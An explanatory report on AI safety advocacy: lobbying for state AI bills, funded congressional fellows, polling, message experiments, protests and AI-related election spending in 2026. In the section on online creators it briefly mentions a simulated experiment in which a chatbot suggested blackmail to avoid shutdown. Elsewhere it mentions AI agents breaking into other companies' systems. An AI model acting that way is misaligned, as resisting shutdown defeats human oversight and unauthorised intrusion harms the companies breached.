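| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
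| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Result | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The two laws kept provisions for informing the public and officials about danger, but not those that would have forced a company to stop. People who think the main problem is ignorance can count the laws as a success, but the laws will seem much less useful to people who expect companies to build superintelligence regardless of what they publish. Incident reports could still provide evidence for a stronger law later.

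Lobbying against large companies can also draw a group into legal disputes. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, by then also a sponsor of SB 53, for material that included communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, but Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the subpoena intimidation. A small group has reason to assume that opposing lawyers may one day read its emails with legislators.

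### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and organised 20 events, including one at which 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that the usual donors had declined to keep funding the group and that it would close within 30 days unless others provided money. It did not raise enough and shut down that year.

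Green-Lowe concluded that people who worry about AI safety should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He argued that Congress was ready to act in spring 2023, after warnings from Bengio, Altman and others, but that the safety movement had no concrete bill and no political network to support one. A group therefore has to draft bills and get to know staffers before a crisis, even if nothing passes for years.

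The appeal was a fundraising request, so it naturally presents CAIP's work as favorably as possible. Most of its figures measure activity rather than results. The accepted edits are better evidence, but outsiders can't check the edits because Green-Lowe could not name the three offices without breaking Washington's conventions. He blames the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible but doesn't show that they would have passed in a more productive one.

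Congress became alarmed again in September 2026, more than a year after CAIP had closed. The White House task force has since told developers to hire outside auditors, a central idea in CAIP's model bill. That supports Green-Lowe's view that donors should pay for preparation. But several bills had already been written when Congress became alarmed, and leaders still refused to schedule a vote. If CAIP had survived, it might have improved a bill, but it would have faced the same refusal.

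Green-Lowe also disagreed with ControlAI about what to request. CAIP's staff got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when they raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but were invited back to meet more senior staff when they raised audits. ControlAI's British results suggest that legislators will sometimes sign statements that advisers expect them to refuse. Both groups may be right about the people they met, because a staffer deciding whether to help with a bill has more to lose than a backbencher signing a statement.

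### The dispute over funded fellows

Funders can also help legislators by paying people to work in their offices. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of its grants reflect effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

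The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $2.9 million in seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Critics in Politico's coverage made two main charges, the first being that the money skewed what Congress talked about. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico article, reported that Open Philanthropy paid for staff in the offices of all three senators Chuck Schumer had chosen to work with him on AI. One researcher said that constant repetition was pushing policymakers to focus on existential risk. Ted Lieu, who had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, wondered why so few of his visitors asked for laws against bias in facial recognition.

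Second, critics charged that the fellows' agenda served large AI companies. Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI early on and had personal ties to Anthropic. The critics said licences and limits on openly released models would protect such companies from smaller rivals.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that concern about catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research. He said that people had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19 arrived, and that it did not want to hide the "genuine and important" disagreement among experts about AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that the advocates sincerely believed what they said. He answered their critics with much the same charge the critics had made, accusing them of belonging to "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists", meaning a paid campaign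 posing as a spontaneous one.

Outside groups have paid for fellows in legislators' offices for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run congressional fellowships since 1973, with scientific societies paying for many of the fellows. It is reasonable to object to this funding, because a fellow sees drafts and advises the member every day but does not appear in the lobbying register.

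If the fellows were meant to make extinction risk Congress's priority, they had little success. According to Green-Lowe, Congress's two main AI reports from that period mention "existential" and "alignment" only in footnotes that dismiss the risk. Schumer's plan focused more on research funding than on binding rules. The network may have had more influence on the executive branch. Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, was crucial in drafting President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

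The charge that safety groups serve big companies was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI was calling for AI licensing, than it is now. Safety groups later sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden the largest companies more than new ones.

Industry figures have continued to make the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic may well gain from a law that requires rivals to do what it already does. But a legislator can judge that from a bill's text, by asking which companies it covers and what compliance would cost a new competitor. Offices that host fellows could also publish who pays the fellows, so that voters can take this into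 account.

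## Public statements, protests and advertising

Unlike lobbyists, who mostly work out of voters' sight, public campaigns try to reach legislators through their voters. A campaign can change what people think about AI, make them care more about a view they already hold, or show legislators a public view they hadn't noticed. Large majorities already want AI rules, so changing more minds would probably achieve little. Making people care more is harder, and experiments suggest that talk of extinction is a poor way to get the public to act.

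### Showing legislators what their voters think

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay by a charity communications specialist, cites research on both sides. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page find that economic elites dominate US policy, while Paul Burstein's review finds that public opinion moves policy, especially on salient issues. Both could be right, since most policy questions never get much attention from voters.

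Legislators may also ignore public opinion because they don't know what it is. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in New Mexico. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, then gave half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

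Some legislators in the other half may have heard the results from colleagues, which would hide part of the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) allowed for this and estimated an effect nearly twice as large. But Coppock (2016) reported a coding error in that analysis, so the original estimate is safer to rely on.

A later, larger effort did not succeed. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to look at a dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and they were no better at judging those opinions afterwards. One possible reason for the difference is that the New Mexico legislators received a few figures about a vote they were about to cast, while the dashboard covered many subjects and wasn't tied to a particular vote.

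An AI group could copy the New Mexico method when a committee is about to vote on a bill. Butler and Nickerson surveyed about 150 people in each of the state's 70 House districts. Surveying as many people in each district represented on a 50-member congressional committee would take about 7,500 interviews. A sample of 150 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a legislator strong support, such as 80% of the district wanting audits, but not to show which side has a majority when opinion is closely divided.

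### Wide support and low salience

In Britain, 85% of adults want stronger AI safety laws and only 10% have confidence in voluntary guidelines, according to Stone's *UK AI Compass Report*, which surveyed 2,774 people. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

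These figures show what people say when a pollster brings up AI. Questions that let people bring it up themselves are a better measure of salience. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The American and British surveys are too different to compare exactly, but many people who agree that AI could end humanity evidently don't think of it unprompted.

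The 9% figure is probably out of date, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found rising concern after the warnings of September 2026. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to the field, cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years across five countries. The foundation is a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety.

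It is less clear how many people would choose a candidate or party because of AI. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web edition of the British survey, says that views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote", and that supporters of regulation are more likely than others to vote and be politically active. But someone can support AI regulation, vote in every election and still choose a party because of the cost of living. Politicians seem to assume that most voters decide on issues other than AI, as the new House majority's focus on healthcare suggests.

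### Open letters and petitions

The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people have also signed. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, did not sign this one.

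Unlike the 2023 statement, the new one calls for a specific policy, so a legislator who agrees knows roughly what to do. Politicians of either party can also point to signatories from their own side. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough, and a bill would have to settle both. Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

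Eleven months after the statement, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have made a ban more respectable, but by then AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. A long list of signatures can achieve little by itself. In a March 2023 letter, the same institute asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

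Petitions can at least force an official response. The UK government replies to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers those with 100,000 for debate. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful internet content. MPs debated the petition, but the government kept the act and announced in 2026 that it would extend it to AI chatbots.

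A much smaller petition, with more than 1,800 signatures, helped stop a proposed data centre in a Pennsylvania town, according to the technology founder's essay. Local officials could refuse the project themselves, and the signers lived near the site. No single official can stop the development of superintelligence, so a petition about it needs a narrower target, such as a committee chair who has refused to hold a hearing.

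### Marches and local events

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's existing harms, led a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated peak attendance at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Transformer that "this will be tiny compared to what comes next." PauseAI US held a smaller rally at the Capitol in April.

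The march drew three hundred people, fewer than one for every two British MPs, so few MPs could have noticed it through their own constituents. Press coverage was more likely to have reached them. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, lists reports in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. The group also calls the march the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI, a distinction that mainly reflects how few such protests there have been.

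The founder's essay compares the 300 marchers with the 1,800 people who signed the Pennsylvania petition and concludes that the risk of extinction does not motivate people. The comparison is unfair, because marching takes most of a Saturday while signing takes a minute. But the essay also counts more than 800 American community groups organising against data centres, and AI safety campaigns have not organised on that scale. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe the movement as small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Rogers suggests learning from climate campaigners, who rallied very different groups by connecting local problems such as traffic pollution to a global one.

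Climate campaigners have also tried holding many small events instead of one large one. Since spring 2026, British community groups have shown a 50-minute film in which experts explain the climate and nature crisis, usually followed by a discussion. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) found that each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's statement in a given week. At that rate, five screenings are associated with roughly double the odds, or about a 2% chance of signing in a given week instead of 1%.

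This is only a correlation, and places that organise screenings probably have more environmentalists, who would press their MP anyway. The audiences were also unusual, since 68% were extremely worried about climate change before the film. Still, local screenings are cheap, and an AI group could test them properly by randomly choosing which constituencies get one first.

### Advertising and online creators

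Political adverts usually change opinions very little. Alexander Coppock and two colleagues tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential race on about 34,000 people, and the average advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Voters know less about superintelligence than they did about those well-known candidates, so adverts about it may have more effect, though no public study appears to have measured this.

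Groups that buy adverts can easily find out which ones work. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on Facebook adverts for Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group that uses civil disobedience. The experiment reached more than 350,000 users in three cities and compared, among other things, an urgent instruction to attend a local event with a polite invitation. AI campaigns could test their adverts in the same way, measuring how many emails to MPs each one prompts.

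AI safety groups now also pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen online creators, some of whom had made videos about climate change or romance novels. The fellowship required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

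Creators can reach far more people than the groups can alone. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. If half of those 1.8 million views came from different people in the United States, each House district would have about 2,000 viewers. If one viewer in a thousand then wrote to their representative, each office would get two letters. Even that many would be useful, but a video that doesn't end with a request may produce none.

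Audiences also reward exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then found a more alarming detail in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail came from a simulation, so nobody was in danger. A constituent who repeats the title to a staffer without mentioning the simulation will look misinformed.

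Opponents see the programmes as manufactured opinion. David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Sponsorship doesn't make a video false, and not all creators repeat their sponsors' views. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers should still be able to see who paid for a video, because a legislator who later learns that public concern began with undisclosed sponsorship could reasonably call it astroturfing.

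### Which messages lead people to act

The most relevant experiment on AI messages is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. According to the founder's essay, the researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured their willingness to act. In its earlier Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said it wanted to measure actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, as well as stated intentions.

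| Harm | Willingness-to-act score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores appear to compare the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but people who have just spent several minutes reading about AI for a survey are much easier to recruit than people scrolling past an advert.

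Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now, and when it affected others they felt responsible for. Most people see extinction as hypothetical and distant, which makes it hard to be angry about. Although extinction would affect everyone's children, readers have no particular child to picture.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst, and messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people push away thoughts of their own death, find it hard to imagine exponential change, and need a victim to rescue, which a story where everyone dies lacks.

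People's concern about AI does not always predict whether they will act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports in *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) that Social Change Lab found people were most concerned about AI in warfare, and infers that warfare is the most likely cause of protests. If both accounts of the research are right, the harm that worries people most is not the one they are most willing to act on. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to persuade people in large experiments and found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing petitions. A campaign that chooses adverts by asking viewers how concerned they feel may therefore miss the adverts most likely to make people act.

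How a campaign describes catastrophe also affects how people respond. In a study of 1,200 Americans, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* found that a fearful message raised perceived risk the most, while a more hopeful one raised support for regulation more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested several stories about AI harms, and the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. So a future catastrophe can move people if the story is about one person, at least when the catastrophe comes from people misusing AI.

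The March trial also took place before the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and other companies. People now have recent examples of loss of control and identifiable companies to be angry with, so the topic might score higher today. Social Change Lab could find out by repeating the trial with a message about the break-ins.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

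Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. They showed participants news headlines about catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that spends its only AI hearing on superintelligence has no time left for facial recognition. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues in the Inquirer that money going to rival AI camps has polarised the field. She says policymakers now embrace or reject "AI safety" as a whole, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

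### What the public hears and what legislators need

ControlAI replies to the message tests that legislators need to hear the true claim, whether or not it is the most popular one. An MP who thinks the problem is chatbots giving bad advice will support a law about chatbots. The tests do not refute this, because the participants were members of the public deciding whether to act, and nobody has run a similar trial on legislators. About half of the British parliamentarians ControlAI briefed signed its statement even though it mentions extinction, but those meetings left time for questions, while people see an advert for only a few seconds.

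The founder's essay accepts much of this and praises ControlAI's briefings. Its only objection is that extinction is the wrong subject for building public pressure. It argues that campaigns about nearer harms can produce rules that also help with larger ones. Its main example is the Online Safety Act, which followed the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram. The act became a broad system of regulation that ministers keep extending. The essay suggests that independent testing and incident reporting for AI products could expand in the same way, but admits that this is its least proven claim.

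Campaigning on popular issues may not reduce catastrophic risk. Voters' anger about data centres led to a bill in Congress about electricity costs, but a company can pay for its own electricity, as several have promised, and continue building superintelligence. Campaigners who use popular issues should attach a provision that reduces catastrophic risk directly, such as outside audits of the most capable models, and check that it survives each amendment.

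Campaigns also have to be honest about their aims. Someone who joins a campaign to protect children from AI companions may feel tricked if they learn that its organisers mainly want to ban superintelligence, and a legislator who received their letters may feel the same. A group can start its adverts with whatever people care about, but it should state its full aims on the page where it collects their names.

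### Disruptive protest

Some activists block roads or gates, damage property or try to get arrested. A movement's radical flank, the part with more extreme tactics or demands, can help moderate groups by making them look reasonable, or hurt them if the public blames the whole movement.

In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that participants supported a moderate group more after reading about a radical group in the same movement that used extreme tactics. Extreme demands without extreme tactics had no such effect. There is also some evidence from real protests. After the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022, researchers including members of Social Change Lab found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth had risen from 50.3% to 52.9%. They had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about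 the protest, so something else could explain such a small change.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a preliminary study of how reading about protests affects people's views. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and randomly selected 100, favouring those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared all 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. The readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue, and the effects on their other views were mixed but mostly positive. AI campaigns most need to raise the salience of their issue, but the study measured opinions just after people had read an article, and the effect may not last.

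Targeting more deserving people may help less than activists expect. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* summarises an experiment in which people judged extreme climate protests about the same whether the targets were a fossil fuel company's employees or shoppers. The lead researcher, Nylund, suggests that participants may have seen both groups as fairly ordinary people. Activists who block an AI company's entrance could have the same problem, because they mostly inconvenience employees, some of whom might otherwise become whistleblowers.

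Extinction Rebellion's blockade of central London in April 2019 is the most hopeful precedent for winning legislators' attention through protest. Parliament declared a climate emergency within weeks, as Social Change Lab discusses in Waging Nonviolence (2025). But school strikes were under way at the same time, most of the public already accepted that climate change was real, and the declaration did not bind the government to act.

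Very little is known about disruptive protest against AI. A small group called Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser explains that members planned to get arrested repeatedly and then plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. They wanted a trial so that they could testify about AI in court. Climate activists have had mixed results with the necessity defence.

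No published study seems to have measured how such blockades affect support for AI rules, and the climate findings may not apply to AI. A radical flank helps moderates only if the public can tell the two apart, and few people could name even one AI safety group. The demands of the moderate groups, ControlAI and PauseAI, may not sound moderate either, since both want to ban or halt the same research that Stop AI opposes.

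Opponents are quick to link violence to peaceful campaigns. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That does not make its writers responsible, and people can sincerely warn of extinction without wanting anyone hurt. But a staffer who has read about the attack may be nervous about meeting anyone who brings up extinction. Campaigners should therefore reject violence publicly before an attack happens, because a statement made afterwards can be dismissed as self-protection.

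## Election spending

Campaigners who can't persuade a legislator can try to replace them. In the 2026 US elections, groups focused on AI spent more than $70 million on congressional races, and those that wanted stricter rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. The industry's candidates did badly in close races that November, but so did most Republicans.

### How money reaches a legislator's decisions

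Money can influence a legislator without anything resembling a bribe. Donors may find it easier to get a meeting. Advertising may change who wins the seat and therefore who votes on the next AI bill. A group with a lot of money to spend can also frighten sitting legislators who think it might target them next, even if it spends nothing against them.

The best evidence is about donors' access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) describes an experiment by the liberal group CREDO Action, which wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all from one party, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group sorted similar offices into sets of three and told one randomly chosen office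 in each set that the visitors were donors. It sent the other offices the same email but called the visitors constituents. The group did not say in either version which politicians had received the donations.

| Most senior person the office offered | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
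| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donors met more senior people but did not get more meetings. The 12.5% and 2.4% figures represent only 8 of 64 offices and 3 of 127, though a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The experiment provides little evidence about effects on legislation, because only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

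Someone who has donated to any campaign could truthfully mention the donation when asking for a meeting about AI. Doing so would probably help them get one, but it would also take a chief of staff's time away from constituents who can't afford to give.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI networks, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

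The Public First network started a few months later to oppose it, and wants stronger safeguards. KERA News (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

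Companies also spend on state elections, which matter because states have passed the main American AI safety laws. The Brennan Center reports that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for candidates in other states.

Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. However, safety groups and populist critics of the industry together spent more on candidates than the industry's side did. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) counts $72.3 million in super PAC spending up to 6 November, with $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics and $27.9 million from the industry's side.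 Other trackers' totals differ somewhat because they include different groups.

The industry's total probably understates its political effort, because candidate spending leaves out much of what nonprofits do. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

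Much of the advertising barely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advert from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI. Fortune (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups in Illinois ran adverts about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies. Candidates who win with this kind of help know who paid for the adverts, even though they have no mandate from voters on AI.

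### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million across the year's primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

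Bores lost even though AI groups spent about twice as much supporting him as opposing him. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million.

The industry can call this a success because its target lost. Before the vote, Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, told Michigan Public that a single junior member would have little effect on AI law (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). She said a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. The $8 million was well spent for the industry if it made a few hundred legislators more hesitant to sponsor AI bills.

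The other reading is that the attack failed. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Bores was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target, which boosted his campaign. He finished second. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, and said on election night that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you", meaning the two AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI", though as a losing candidate he had a reason to look for a benefit.

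Nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. The second reading fits the district's result better, since the seat went to someone who wants AI safety rules. But if the spending frightened legislators elsewhere, the main evidence would be bills they never introduced, which outsiders can't count.

The race also looks like a poor investment for safety donors. The value of supporting a candidate is the increase in their chance of winning multiplied by how much better they would be than the alternative. Bores knew far more than most politicians about writing AI law, but Lasher was already sympathetic to safety concerns. The same $15 million might have achieved more if spread across several races where the leading candidates disagreed about AI.

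### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

The next morning, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reported that one of the undecided races, in Michigan's 4th district, had also gone against the crypto industry, bringing the total to at least ten losses in thirteen races.

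These totals mostly reflect crypto spending. More than $64 million of the $74.7 million was crypto money spent in one race to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The AI groups mostly avoided close general-election races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to those races.

White's race-by-race list makes it possible to separate the AI money and sort it by side. The table includes money from primaries for the same seats.

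| Race | Industry-aligned AI money | Pro-regulation AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | None listed | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | None listed | Josh Turek (D) |
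| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | None listed | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

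The industry spent roughly $6.7 million in these races, all of it on losing candidates. The pro-regulation groups spent about $2.5 million on the winning side and $1 million on a losing candidate.

Party probably explains more of the results in the table than AI policy does. Every candidate the industry backed in the table was a Republican, in a very bad year for Republicans. A Republican backed by Public First in Alabama also lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. Other wealthy spenders also did badly. Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

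### Why a high win rate can mean little

Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates won. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

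A group can raise its win rate as high as it likes by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Those donations may still earn goodwill, but they don't change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its win rate would be equally uninformative.

Safety advocates should be just as careful with their own side's win records. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports rules on AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. All five candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers fund, lost. If most of those candidates were Republicans in close races, the Democratic wave could have produced the same results without either group's help.

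A high win rate can still frighten legislators who don't look at how the group achieved it. After Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake took the credit, and the head of the crypto company Coinbase said that being anti-crypto was a good way to end a career. Brown's return in 2026 makes that threat less believable, including for AI groups that hoped to use it. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

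### Data centres, power bills and catastrophe

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These votes are better evidence of voters' views on AI than any congressional race, because each measure concerned only a data centre. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

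In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people named government corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. In polls cited in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a third of voters likewise put the economy first.

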